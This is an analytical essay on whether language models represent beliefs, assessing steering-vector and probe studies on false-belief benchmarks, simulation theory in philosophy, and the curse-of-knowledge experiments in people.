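The direction clearly affects tasks other than the one that produced it. On forward action, it worked about as well as a direction fitted to that task, which brought false-belief accuracy to 0.41 for Mistral and 0.60 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's results are less convincing. Its gain of 0.07 on the backward task is about seven stories, since the changed answers are listed out of 100, and random directions moved its false-belief scores by up to 0.06 in the same table. On the backward task, DeepSeek got both versions right for 0.28 of stories after steering and 0.32 with a random direction.

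### A belief, or a push away from reality?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that these directions might serve more generally as belief representations. But every false-belief question has only two options, and the wrong one is the real state of affairs. A vector that made the model less likely to name the real state would therefore raise false-belief scores on all three tasks, even if it carried no information about what Noor believes.

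The true-belief stories can separate these readings, because there the real state is the right answer. Let $t$ be the accuracy on true-belief stories and $f$ the accuracy on false-belief stories. If the model always gives a valid answer, it names the real state in a share $t$ of the stories in which Noor saw the change, and in a share $1-f$ of those in which she didn't. The difference,

$$D = t - (1-f) = t + f - 1,$$

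measures how much the model's answer depends on what Noor saw. A push away from reality that merely trades true-belief errors for false-belief errors leaves $D$ where it was.

This nearly happened on the backward task. Mistral's accuracy fell by 0.18 on the true-belief stories and rose by 0.16 on the others, so $D$ went from 0.13 to 0.11. DeepSeek's fell by 0.07 and rose by 0.07, leaving $D$ at 0.14. On forward action $D$ did rise, from 0.22 to 0.30 for Mistral and from 0.25 to 0.32 for DeepSeek. Those stories still include a sentence about whether Noor saw the swap, which the backward stories omit. The benefit of the vector disappeared when the model had to infer the belief from an action. Poor transfer is probably not the whole explanation, since a direction that Zhu and colleagues fitted to the backward task itself lowered Mistral's true-belief accuracy from 0.91 to 0.61.

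A higher $D$ doesn't prove that the vector carries a belief, either. Mistral starts close to the ceiling on true-belief stories, so a uniform push can correct many answers on the false-belief stories while spoiling few on the true-belief ones. If the model was already slightly less inclined to name the real state when Noor had missed the swap, pushing every answer away from the real state by the same amount would flip mainly those answers, and $D$ would rise. This requires the model to already have some information about what Noor saw, but the vector need not add any.

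In true-belief stories, Noor's belief matches reality, so a vector that uniformly pushes answers away from reality cannot raise accuracy. A vector that strengthened the model's record of her belief should raise it wherever there is room for improvement. DeepSeek had plenty of room, but its true-belief accuracy fell on all three tasks. Zhu and colleagues attribute part of Mistral's loss on forward belief to answers in an invalid format, which may also explain some of the other losses. Even so, DeepSeek's scores fit a push away from reality better than a stronger record of Noor's belief.

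An intermediate possibility is that adding the steering direction marks Noor as mistaken, because the direction comes from statements that are true for Noor and false for the reader. This would also improve the false-belief answers and spoil some of the true-belief ones. The control question about what the pitcher really contains would distinguish this from a general push, since only the push should corrupt that answer. Zhu and colleagues checked that steering left general abilities intact (Mistral's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 57.5% to 57.7%), but MMLU questions don't contrast reality with anyone's belief.

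Neither a push nor a marker specifies what Noor believes. With two options this doesn't matter, since ruling out the real state leaves only the right answer. Baron-Cohen and colleagues gave the children they tested a third place to choose from for a related reason. If the milk could be oat, almond or soy, and steering strengthened Noor's belief that it is oat, the false-belief answers should move to oat, not soy.

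### From BigToM to another benchmark

In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues also tested transfer to a less similar task, using the heads and directions from BigToM's forward belief task to steer Mistral on ToMi. ToMi is an older benchmark whose stories are lists of short sentences from templates. In one story, Evelyn and Owen enter a cellar where a belt is in the bathtub, Evelyn leaves, and Owen moves the belt to an envelope. The story doesn't mention what Evelyn saw, so the model has to infer from her exit that she missed the move.

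Steering raised Mistral's accuracy on ToMi's false-belief questions from 63.8% to 71.0%, while a random direction gave 63.3%. Accuracy over the whole benchmark rose from 66.0% to 67.9%. The benchmark also includes questions whose right answer is the real location, and a strong push away from reality should have lowered accuracy on those by more than the overall result implies. Still, if false-belief questions make up more than about a quarter of the benchmark, accuracy on the rest must have fallen slightly. The random direction changed the overall score by 1.7 points, so a difference of this size may well be noise.

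This is the paper's best evidence that the direction is not tied to one style of story. The appendix also reports that heads whose probes do well on BigToM tend to do well on ToMi (a correlation of 0.86). That is weaker evidence, because Zhu and colleagues fitted separate probes to each benchmark and the directions they found were only moderately similar.

A successful transfer shows more when the benchmarks differ more. *PICTURE* (2026), a paper on prompting methods, contrasts ToMi's structured templates with BigToM's more natural narratives, but in both a character typically misses a change in the world. ToMi may also contain spurious correlations. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) describes a version that other researchers paraphrased for this reason, and models do worse on it. FANToM, a third benchmark that *PICTURE* uses, would be a more demanding target.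 In it, people talk in a group, one of them leaves and comes back, and what the characters know comes largely from what others have said. A vector from BigToM that only tracked what Noor saw would be unlikely to work there, so success would suggest that the vector also tracks what characters hear.

### Vectors made by contrasting answers

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, repeated the transfer within BigToM on two families of models, Llama-2 and Pythia, with a different kind of vector. Their method does without probes. For each story $p$ they took a right answer $c^+$ and a wrong answer $c^-$, and averaged the difference in the residual stream:

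$$v_{\ell} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(p,\,c^+,\,c^-)\,\in\,S}\left[a_{\ell}(p,c^+) - a_{\ell}(p,c^-)\right],$$

where $a_{\ell}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and $S$ is the set of examples. They computed the vectors on forward belief, applied them to all three tasks, and report significant improvements across tasks.

This recipe was not designed for mindreading, but it can make it less likely that the vector just pushes the model away from reality. In a true-belief story the right answer names the real state, and in a false-belief story the wrong answer does. If the set contains equal numbers of each, whatever the model uses to encode "this is really so" largely cancels out of the average. The vector may still be a general direction for right answers, which could be tested by using it on questions that have nothing to do with minds.

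Bortoletto and colleagues also trained probes on shuffled labels, and these performed at chance, so the real probes did not succeed merely because they had enough parameters to fit anything. But shuffling destroys every pattern in the labels, so this control can't distinguish probes that found beliefs from probes that found something correlated with beliefs in these stories. The real probes also lost accuracy after some changes of wording that should not have mattered, which makes even the weakest kind of transfer in the table uncertain.

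In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2025) applied the method to Gemma-3-4B, one of Google's small open models. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) included the paper in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026*. Chulo and Joshi built their vector from 752 examples, half with true beliefs and half with false ones, and tested it on 1,000 false-belief questions. Steering raised accuracy from 32.5% to 46.7%. It corrected 217 answers, so it must also have made about 75 correct answers wrong.

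After steering, Gemma still scored below chance on two-option questions. Chulo and Joshi don't report true-belief accuracy, so we can't calculate $D$ or tell whether steering reduced it. The vector and the test both came from forward-belief questions, and BigToM has only 200 story templates, so training and test questions probably share many stories. Gemma's score before steering is also puzzlingly low for a 2025 model, since *Simulated Annealing Enhances Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* reports near-ceiling scores for small models. Gemma had to answer with a single letter, which may have caused it trouble, as it did for Mistral.

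They mainly wanted to know why steering helped. They trained probes for 45 "cognitive actions" on short first-person texts that Gemma had written, and found that steering raised the readings for perceiving emotion and lowered those for questioning and convergent thinking. They infer that emotional understanding, not analytical reasoning, underlies successful mindreading in the model. This might suit simulation theory, but the evidence is correlational. Testing it would require suppressing the emotional readings and seeing whether the improvement disappears.

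### Probes for video

Transfer to a new modality would rule out any explanation based on words. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, came closest to trying it, with two models that accept both video and text. They built GridToM, a set of short animations seen from above. In a typical animation, a white triangle goes into a red room while a yellow triangle watches. The yellow triangle then enters a green room and either leaves its door open or closes it, and the white triangle moves to a purple room. The model must choose where the yellow triangle thinks the white one is.

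Li and colleagues found that linear probes on many attention heads could separate right from wrong beliefs in GridToM. To check that their method generalises, they repeated the probing experiments on MMToM-QA, a benchmark of videos of a person looking for things at home. The method worked there too, but they don't report applying a probe trained on one dataset to the other. The result therefore doesn't show that a belief code transfers between the two video benchmarks, or between text and video. They steered the models only on GridToM, because MMToM-QA lacked suitable pairs of positive and negative videos.

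Steering improved the accuracy of LLaVA-Next-Video-7B, one of the two models, on both true-belief stories (from 53.2% to 63.8%) and false-belief stories (from 42.8% to 51.6%). Just pushing answers away from reality can't improve both. The share of pairs with both versions right rose from 0.8% to 22.0%, although guessing would reach about 25%.

The results for the other model, Qwen2-VL-7B, point the same way but contain a discrepancy. The model began with the opposite bias, scoring 26.6% on true-belief stories and 97.0% on false-belief ones, and steering brought these scores to 60.4% and 97.4%. A model with those two scores must get both versions right in at least 57.8% of pairs, but the paper reports 31.2%. Either one of the figures is wrong or the researchers counted pairs in a way they don't explain.

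It is also unclear what the vector encodes. For the false-belief stories, the positive training examples showed the video as the yellow triangle saw it, with everything beyond the closed door masked, while the negative examples showed the complete video. The probe may therefore have learned to recognise masked frames. Training and test stories also came from the same 27 maps. If a probe trained on GridToM could decode Noor's belief about the milk, neither the masking nor the maps could explain its success.

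Even that result would not distinguish between the three theories, because both Noor and the yellow triangle believe what they last saw. A marker for "missed the last change" would work in both cases, and it could serve as evidence about a belief in theory-theory, a signal to keep the reader's knowledge out in simulation theory, or a sign that a registration is out of date in the minimal account. A few BigToM stories involve beliefs about things the character never saw. Mei, a pearl diver, sees an oyster that looks the right size and age to hold a pearl, and doesn't notice when an octopus opens it and finds nothing. A vector that had learned only to retrieve a character's last encounter with an object should fail on her story, because she never saw a pearl.

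## What simulation theory asks for: the same machinery for oneself and others

To work out that Mei expects a pearl, a reader has to know something about oysters. The rule that people believe what they see isn't enough, because Mei saw only a shell of a promising size and age. Simulation theorists say that the reader thinks about the oyster from Mei's position and assumes she reaches the same conclusion. If a language model did this, the parts it uses to answer questions about oysters would also help produce its answers about Mei, and changing those parts would change both sets of answers.

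### Goldman, Gordon and Heal

Modern simulation theory began in 1986, when the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal separately published criticisms of theory-theory. Alvin Goldman then did much to make it prominent. The three disagree about how simulation works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) compares Goldman's account with Gordon's using the example of Tom, who believes that Fido is a dog and that all dogs enjoy watching television. An observer who knows this will conclude that Tom thinks Fido enjoys watching television.

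In Goldman's account (2006), the observer works out Tom's belief in three stages. She imagines believing the two things Tom believes and feeds these pretend beliefs into her own reasoning, which produces the pretend belief that Fido enjoys television. She then notices by introspection that the result is a belief, and finally attributes it to Tom. Her reasoning runs "off-line", so the result doesn't become one of her own opinions. She also has to quarantine anything she knows about Fido that Tom doesn't.

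Gordon's account does not rely on introspection. He starts from the philosopher Gareth Evans's remark that people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is so. If someone is asked whether she believes that Manchester is bigger than Sheffield, she thinks about the two cities and does not examine her own mind. Gordon applies the same procedure, which he calls the ascent routine, inside the simulation. To find out whether Tom believes that Fido enjoys television, the observer imagines being Tom, asks whether Fido enjoys television, and reports the answer as Tom's belief. She must imagine being Tom in Tom's situation, not being herself in it. Gordon thinks that in most cases this imagining already represents the other person's state of mind, and the observer need not apply the concept of belief.

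Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, argues that the ability to think about someone's thoughts extends the ability to think about whatever those thoughts concern. Anyone who wants to know what follows from a person's belief about bank rates therefore has to think about bank rates. A theory-theorist, she says, treats thoughts about bank rates as a different subject from bank rates, much as babies are a different subject, so someone could in principle know a lot about one and nothing about the other. Heal's claim is about abilities and leaves the mechanism open.

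Heal concedes to theory-theory that people may well know general truths, such as that beliefs and desires lead to actions. But she thinks no such generality is enough to predict what a person with particular beliefs and a particular desire will do. To predict that, someone has to entertain the beliefs and think through their consequences. A theory that made such predictions would have to specify which of countless background facts matter in each case. Researchers in artificial intelligence had found that problem very hard, and small children would have to know its solution tacitly. Heal also thinks simulation has limits. We can use it to predict that someone who wants sushi, and thinks Yama Sushi delivers it, will call Yama Sushi, but not to predict how someone will feel after taking a drug, because that depends on chemistry rather than reasons.

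Heal's version is the easiest to look for in a language model, because it requires only that the model rely on its own knowledge of a subject when it answers questions about what other people think about that subject. Goldman's version requires a state that the model recognises as a belief, and Gordon's requires a shift of viewpoint that nobody has defined for a machine.

### Resemblance and reuse

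Under the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one mental state simulates another only if it resembles the other, has the function of resembling it, and is produced by reusing the same mechanism. A mental image of a banana, for example, resembles seeing one and reuses the visual system. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that resemblance isn't enough, because a theory could also produce it. For example, a super-reasoner called Rosanna might know so much about vision that she could calculate what Lisa's view of a banana is like and form an accurate image of it. Her image would resemble Lisa's experience, but a theory would have produced it. Hurley therefore defined simulation by reuse. Goldman replied that reuse isn't enough either, since someone who visualises the Golden Gate Bridge reuses the visual system but isn't simulating Lisa's view of the banana.

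Similar activations in a language model for "I think the milk is oat" and "Noor thinks the milk is oat" would show that the model processes the two sentences similarly, but not whether it uses the same machinery for both. Evidence of reuse has to come from interventions that change the machinery involved in one case and check whether the other changes too.

In one sense, though, reuse in a transformer is trivial, because every sentence passes through the same layers. Theory-theorists don't deny that the same brain makes a person's own decisions and predicts other people's. Heal quotes a more precise criterion from Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols, two critics of simulation theory. By this criterion, theory-theory is right if people's predictions depend on a tacit theory stored outside the system that makes their own decisions. Even a complete spare copy of that system, kept only for predicting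 other people, would count as a theory. Heal doubts that anything important in philosophy depends on whether there is one copy or two, and she warns that, as claims about mechanisms, the two theories risk becoming the same theory. But the number of copies matters a great deal to an experimenter, because training could store the same fact in two places, and an edit to one would leave the other intact.

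### Predicting people without knowing how they work

If I predict your decision by running my own decision-making, my prediction will reflect how I really decide, including habits I'm unaware of. Suppose people ask more for a lottery ticket if they chose the number themselves, and hardly anyone knows this. A simulator who imagines choosing a ticket and then selling it should arrive at the higher price without knowing why. If people instead predict the same price whether or not the seller chose the number, their ignorance of the effect has affected their prediction, as we would expect if they were consulting a theory with a gap in it.

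Stich and Nichols call predictions "cognitively penetrable" if they depend on the predictor's psychological knowledge. *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation* describes experiments they ran with Alan Leslie and David Klein on whether predictions of behavior are penetrable in this way. A simulationist can reply that a predictor who got it wrong used the wrong inputs, since imagining that one picked a ticket may not create the attachment that really picking it does. That reply is fair for any one experiment, but simulationists could use it to explain away almost any wrong prediction.

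Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, came to think that "simulation" covers too many processes to make it useful to ask whether simulation theory is correct. Some of these processes clearly occur, such as what they call actual-situation simulation, which requires no pretending. For example, one can guess whether a friend will find a sentence ungrammatical by reading it oneself. Simulation that runs off-line on pretend beliefs is still controversial, and Stich and Nichols think its defenders have yet to explain the evidence of cognitive penetrability. They also call Heal's restriction of simulation to rational processes unprincipled.

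An experimenter can create the unknown habit in a language model. They could train the model to ask more for lottery tickets it has chosen, check that it still denies that people in general do this, and then ask what price a character called Dana will set for a ticket she has chosen. If the model predicts Dana's behavior by running its own choices, it should predict a higher price after the training. An unchanged price would be evidence against simulation theory for this kind of decision. A higher price would be weaker evidence for the theory, because the training may have taught the model that characters in stories about lottery tickets behave this way, even if it still denies that people in general do.

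### What "oneself" could be

The lottery experiment treats the model's own choices as its self. "Self" could also refer to two other things, so researchers looking for shared machinery need to say which they mean.

| What counts as the model's own | Example | What sharing would mean | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader's view of the story | The chocolate is now in the green cupboard | The process that works out where things are from the events in the story also works out where Maxi thinks they are, from the events he knows about | Disabling that process spoils answers about reality and leaves answers about Maxi intact |
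| Stored knowledge of the world | Whales breathe with lungs | When a character thinks an animal is a whale, the model uses its own facts about whales to infer what else the character thinks | Changing a fact changes the model's own answers but not those about the character |
| The model's own choices as an assistant | It prefers a sure gain to a gamble | The process that makes these choices also predicts other people's | Changing its choices leaves its predictions of other people's choices unchanged |

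Of the candidates for a model's self, false-belief experiments measure the reader's view, because that is all a probe for what is true in the story can pick up. It is an odd sort of self, since it lasts for one story and any other reader would have the same one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, simulationists assume that people start by attributing their own current states to others and adjust when they notice a relevant difference. A model doing this would start from the reader's view and remove what Maxi missed. Quarantine failures, in which the reader's knowledge leaks into the simulation, would show up as answers that name the real location.

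Stored knowledge comes closest to Heal's idea. Unlike the reader's view, it is in the weights before the story begins, because training put it there. The model's choices as an assistant are closest to what Goldman had in mind, but they usually develop last, because developers train a model on ordinary text before teaching it to act as a helpful assistant.

An experiment can give different results for the three. A model might use what it knows about whales to fill in what Ben thinks about them, but predict his gambles from general knowledge of how people gamble. Simulation theory would then correctly describe only some of the model's mindreading.

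### Ben's whale

Heal's claim leads to a test that we can run on a model but not on a person. Suppose a story says that Ben sees a basking shark and takes it for a whale. We then ask the model whether Ben thinks the animal breathes with lungs, gills or skin. The right answer is lungs, which the story never mentions, so the model has to use something it learned in training to get from "Ben thinks it is a whale" to "Ben thinks it has lungs."

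The experimenter now edits the model's stored fact so that it answers that whales breathe through their skin. Existing methods can make this kind of change, such as giving a famous building a new location, by rewriting a small part of a model's weights. Simulation theory predicts that the model will then say Ben thinks the animal breathes through its skin. A model with a separate store of what people believe about whales could still answer "lungs".

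Skin has to be one of the options, because if the edit gave whales gills, the new answer about Ben would match the real animal and we couldn't tell whether the model was reusing the edited fact or tending to say what is true. The edit has to be in the weights, because replacing the activations for the word "whale" in the sentence about Ben might change what the model takes Ben to believe, which is a different experiment. The edit also has to change the fact, not just link two words. To check this, one can add Cora, who sees that the animal is a shark, and Dan, who also takes it for a whale but remarks in the story that whales have lungs. The edited model should still answer "gills" for Cora and "lungs" for Dan.

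The test should also use facts that hardly anyone gets wrong. Many people wrongly think that bats are blind. If Ben thinks there is a bat in his attic, a model that predicts people's beliefs well might answer that he thinks the animal is blind, even if it answers correctly that bats can see. To do this it needs information about popular opinion, and simulationists accept that people adjust for known differences like this between themselves and others.

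If the answer about Ben were still "lungs" after a successful edit, this would count against Heal's account of this inference, unless the model had a second copy of the fact. One could look for a copy by finding which components affect the answer about Ben and checking whether they also affect any of the model's own answers about whales.

If the answer changed to "skin", we could rule out a theory with its own separate store of what people think about everything, which is the kind Heal argues against, but not every kind of theory-theory. A model with a general theory of belief could take its facts about whales from its own memory, just as Chandra and colleagues' memo takes its facts about bars from the programmer. It would need only a rule that people know the ordinary facts and draw the obvious conclusions. So the test is better at refuting simulation than at confirming it over this modest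 kind of theory-theory. The minimal account makes no prediction, because a registration doesn't include how Ben thinks the animal breathes.

### Does a model understand itself before it understands others?

People sometimes take simulation theory to imply that a mindreader must understand its own mind first. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) bears on this claim. It uses a text game in which the model is player A, teamed with B against C and D. The model reads a description of players entering and leaving a room and putting objects into containers. Players in the room see everything that happens there, while players outside see only who comes and goes. At the end, the model learns which player will have to name the contents of a container. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before that player answers, the model can ask a player what is in a container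 or tell a player, each for a half-point penalty, or it can pass without penalty.

The right action depends on who knows what. When B has to answer, the model should tell B what is there now if B missed a swap, and pass if B saw it. When the model itself has to answer, it should ask B if it left the room while others stayed behind, since the contents may have changed, and pass if it was there to the end. The conditions are balanced so that a model that always gives the same one of the two plausible answers scores 50%.

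Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 and ten people recruited from online groups interested in AI alignment. Each model answered 26 scenarios ten times. The people did well on every part of the test. When the models had to answer without first writing out any reasoning, most of the older ones performed at chance on every part. The most recent ones matched people at judging what others knew, but none did notably better than chance at recognising that its own information might be out of date, and newer models were no better at this than older ones. When the models could reason in writing first, the best were nearly perfect on every part.

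The models made mistakes even though they could follow the rules of the game. Ackerman gave models that had shown at least partial success a list of what each player knew in place of the story. Their score rose from 53% to 92% on the self-knowledge scenarios and from 89% to 98% on the matching scenarios about the teammate. In another control, six models read the original stories but answered direct questions instead of choosing an action. They were right 95% of the time about whether the teammate knew and 99.7% of the time about what a mistaken teammate believed, but only 62% of the time about their own knowledge, with individual models ranging from 50% to about 78%.

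These models improved at tracking what other people know but not at noticing their own ignorance. That is the opposite of what we would expect if a system had to model itself first, but simulation theory doesn't assume this. A simulator has to *have* beliefs and reason with them. In Goldman's version she must also recognise that what she has produced is a belief, but she doesn't have to suspect that it is out of date. Gordon's ascent routine would even produce the models' mistake. Asked whether it knows what is in the bag, a system using the routine considers what is in the bag, finds "a stapler" in the story, and concludes that it knows. Ackerman observed something similar in the models' written reasoning. Models did better when they referred to themselves as "I" rather than "you", but those that used "I" most heavily kept insisting that they knew things.

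Children may develop in the same order. Ackerman cites a study of children's awareness of their own ignorance that found an analogous ability only after age five, about a year after most children start to pass false-belief tasks.

The comparison between self and other also has a flaw. When B misses a swap, the story describes it, so the model can compare what happened with what B saw, but when the model's own character leaves the room, the story can't describe what happens next, and the model has to infer that something might have happened. The models may struggle to reason about events missing from the text, whoever missed them. One could check this by having B leave with the model's character and asking whether B can still be sure what is in the bag. If the models failed there too, the deficit would have little to do with the self.

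Ackerman looked only at the models' answers, so even identical scores for themselves and for others would not have been evidence that the models use the same components for both.

### Simulation that researchers put there

Two lines of work can look like evidence that language models simulate, but in both of them the researchers supplied the simulation.

*Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) bases a prompting method on simulation theory. The model first lists the events in the story that a character knows about. It then answers the question from a second prompt that contains only those events. On false-belief questions from ToMi, this raised GPT-4's accuracy from 25.5% to 87.75%, compared with 74.25% when the model was prompted to reason step by step. On BigToM, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 41% to 70.5%.

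This method puts the mindreading in the first prompt. By the second, the swap is gone from the story, so the model can answer "oat milk" by reporting what the text says is in the pitcher. The first step only requires judging which events Noor witnessed, and a rule about who was present would be enough for that. The results suggest that a model's ordinary reading comprehension gives the right answers when it works on the right subset of events, as simulation theory requires, but not that these models selected the subset without help. If they had, the extra prompt would have helped little, and Wilf and colleagues found that putting both steps into one prompt worked much less well.

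Marc Carauleanu and colleagues (2024) intervened in training instead. *Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) describes their method as reducing the distance between a model's representation of itself and its representations of other agents or people, with the aim of making the model safer and more honest. Because the training is meant to produce this resemblance, finding it afterwards is not evidence of how a model without that training reads minds. Hurley's argument also applies, since two activation patterns can become more alike without one mechanism producing both. Kuhn and colleagues add that the method depends on correctly identifying which activations represent the self and which represent others.

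Kuhn and colleagues built simulation into a much simpler system, which shows what reuse looks like when it is known to be present. They trained an agent to collect food on a 15-by-15 grid. A copy of that agent then watched another agent, which had learned to reach the lower-left edge, while a decoy wandered at random. The copy had to interpret the other agent's behaviour as that of an agent like itself. It adjusted what it took the other agent to value, while a penalty kept its way of perceiving the grid and predicting the effects of moves close to what it had started with. After 35 episodes it could play the other agent's game far better than a random walker and almost as well as that agent did.

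Cuzzolin recommends this starting point for machines in general, arguing that one's own thinking is the best available guide to an agent one has never met. But Kuhn and colleagues compare their system only with a random walker and the agent it was copying, not with a system that started without any experience of its own, so we can't tell how much starting with that experience helped.

### Whether a language model has anything to simulate with

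A sceptic can object to all of these experiments because simulation requires a mind. The definitions of simulation discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy all require both the original state and the copy to be mental states. If a language model has no beliefs, it has nothing to run off-line, and when an edited fact about whales changes the answer about Ben, the model has merely looked up the same entry for two purposes. Gordon's view is stricter. He argues that to represent something as having a mind is to represent it as another "I", whose place one might take in imagination, and a system without its own point of view could not do that.

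One can reply by dropping the word "mental" from the definition and keeping the requirement of reuse. This gives up the claim that the model understands Ben as a person does, but leaves an answerable question about which parts of the model do what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar possibility against Gordon, that someone could predict and explain behaviour with a theory of internal states without thinking of them as the states of a subject.

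The objection is harder to answer when it rests on the difference between using a mechanism and reusing it for something other than its main job. In people, the main job of decision-making is to make one's own decisions, and predicting other people's is a second use. A language model first learns to continue text by many writers and about many characters, and only later learns to answer as one particular assistant, so its own choices as an assistant may be the second use. In that case, if those choices shared machinery with its predictions about Dana, the model would be using what it learned about people to produce its own behaviour, which is nearly the reverse of what Goldman proposed.

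The edited-knowledge test partly avoids this problem, because a model has its facts about whales before anyone trains it as an assistant. One could run the test on the same model before and after that training. The lottery experiment is more vulnerable to it. To interpret the results, one would have to know whether the model could already predict sellers like Dana before it had any choices of its own.

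## Reality bias and the curse of knowledge as evidence about mechanism

Young children who fail the false-belief task say that Sally will look in the box, where the marble actually is. Mistral made the same kind of mistake in about two out of three false-belief stories before Zhu and colleagues steered it. Simulation theorists read such answers as failures of quarantine, in which the child or model simulates Sally but doesn't keep its own knowledge out of the simulation. But a child or model can also give the same wrong answer by reporting where the marble is, without thinking about Sally at all.

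Reality bias means answering a question about someone's belief with what is actually true. A child can show it without considering Sally at all, by taking "Where will Sally look?" to mean "Where is the marble?" With the curse of knowledge, the answerer does estimate what Sally believes, but the answerer's own knowledge pulls the estimate towards the truth to some degree. *Children Are Cursed* (Birch and Bloom) suggests that young children's trouble with false beliefs is at least partly a strong form of this curse. Three- to five-year-olds showed the bias, the younger ones more strongly, and only when they knew more than the other person.

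One formula covers both errors:

$$r(x) = (1-\lambda)\,s(x) + \lambda\,k(x).$$

Here $r(x)$ is the answerer's rating of how likely Sally is to look in place $x$, $s(x)$ is the rating the answerer would give if she considered only Sally's situation, and $k(x)$ is how likely the answerer thinks the marble is to be there. When $\lambda$ is 1, the answer is pure reality bias. When it is small but above zero, the answerer has the curse of knowledge. A question with two options can't detect a small $\lambda$, because someone with a $\lambda$ of 0.1 still chooses the basket every time.

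### Vicki's violin

Birch and Bloom (2007), in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs*, therefore asked adults to answer in percentages. In their story, Vicki puts her violin in a blue container, one of four in different colours, and leaves. Her sister Denise moves the violin, then rearranges the containers so that the red one stands where the blue one was. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look in each container first. Only the participants' knowledge varies between versions of the story, while Vicki's belief stays the same.

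The table gives the average rating of the red container in this study and in the largest of seven later replications.

| What participants knew about the violin | Original study | Largest replication |
|---|---|---|
| It is in "another container" | 23% | 17% |
| It is in the red container, now in the blue one's old place | 34% | 22% |
| It is in the purple container, which is somewhere else | 19% | 16% |

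Participants who knew that the violin was in the red container also rated the blue one lower, at 59% instead of 71%. Knowing that it was in the purple container did not significantly change the ratings of either the purple or the blue one. Birch and Bloom concluded that adults' own knowledge distorts their judgement when there is a plausible reason for the other person to act in line with it, such as Vicki going back to the old spot.

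That condition is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of failed quarantine. In the formula, learning where the violin is raises $k$ for that container from about one third to 1, so its rating should rise by $2\lambda/3$, whichever container it is. The red container gained 11 points, which makes $\lambda$ about 0.17, and the purple one should have gained 11 points too. A simulator could discard results that make no sense, but she would then need some idea of how Vicki could sensibly act.

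The effect is also smaller than it first appeared. *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* (Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt, 2014) reports the seven replications, with 3,074 people in all. In the pooled data, knowing that the violin was in the red container still raised that container's rating, but the standardised difference was 0.20, compared with 0.47 in the original study, and the rating of the blue container did not fall reliably. A study as small as the original would detect an effect of that size only about one time in six.

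One replication told an extra group that Denise had rearranged the containers but nothing about her touching the violin. They rated the red container at 29%, compared with 22% among people who knew only that the violin had moved. The extra group had no private knowledge about the violin that could affect their ratings, so part of the red rating must come from people expecting Vicki to return to the violin's old spot.

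Samuel (2022), in *A curse of knowledge or a curse of uncertainty?*, changed the story to a father whose children move a ball. Among 380 people, knowing that the ball was in the red box did not significantly raise that box's rating (19%, compared with 16%). But people who knew where the ball was gave a combined 10% to two boxes that played no part in the story, while people who knew only that it had moved gave them 20%. Samuel suggests that participants who felt uncertain attributed their uncertainty to the father, who had no reason to be uncertain. The influence of participants' own state of mind could explain this, but the formula predicts that the red box's rating would also be 10 points lower among people who didn't know where the ball was, and it was only three points lower.

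### The argument from error

Whatever its exact size, the curse of knowledge is no problem for simulation theory, since a simulator who doesn't adjust her inputs enough will show it. Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, concedes this, and rests her case against the theory on other errors. She compares mindreading with everyday physics. An inner tube leaves a spiral waterslide a foot above the pool, and many people asked about its path draw a curve, because they hold a mistaken theory of motion. Someone who tried it with a toy tube on a scale model might make mistakes too, but they would scatter around the right answer. The argument then has five steps:

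1. A simulator uses her own mind as a working model of the other person's, so she needs no beliefs about how minds work.
2. Apart from random slips, such a method can go wrong only if the simulator feeds it the wrong inputs.
3. People's errors about other minds are systematic, and they match what people believe about minds.
4. Wrong inputs don't explain why the errors take this particular form.
5. People must therefore be using their beliefs about minds, which amount to a slightly mistaken theory.

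Saxe's clearest case is Ted Ruffman's experiment with beads. A child and an adult see a round dish of red and green beads and a square dish of yellow ones. Someone moves a bead from the round dish into a bag, under cover, and only the child knows that it is green. Asked what colour the adult thinks it is, most four-year-olds say red. A child who simulated the adult but forgot to set aside her own knowledge would say green, and one who did set it aside would say that the adult doesn't know. The children weren't guessing at random, since none of them said yellow. Saxe infers that they use a false rule that people who don't know something get it wrong.

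Adults sometimes overestimate other people and sometimes underestimate them. They expect others to reason better than they actually do, which is why the results of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments still surprise readers. But in one study, husbands and wives expected their partners to claim credit for the good things in the marriage and avoid blame for the bad ones, but the partners claimed responsibility for both about equally.

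### Replies, and a third explanation

Short and Riggs (2016), in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*, reject step 4. They propose that simulators don't reproduce other people's biases because they are calmer than the people they simulate. In Milgram's experiment, 26 of 40 participants gave what they thought was the strongest electric shock, while 14 students who read a description, with no experimenter standing over them, predicted that at most 3% would. For the beads, Short and Riggs suggest that the child correctly tells herself to ignore "green" when working out what the adult knows, but then can't use "green" as an answer either, which leaves only red.

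The reply explains some errors better than others. Calm predictors should overestimate other people's rationality, but that does not explain why spouses were too cynical, and Short and Riggs admit that the difference in emotion is harder to spot in that case. When researchers asked students to predict the spouses' answers and explain their predictions, 83% mentioned self-interest for at least one kind of event. That sounds like a theory, although people may explain a prediction with a theory they didn't use to make it.

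Other errors favour simulation. Lee Ross and colleagues asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a large "REPENT" sign. Those who agreed estimated that 60% of students would do it, and those who refused estimated 27%. A simulator starts from her own decision, so she should overestimate how many people would choose as she did. A theory would produce this error only if it included an extra rule that other people are like oneself.

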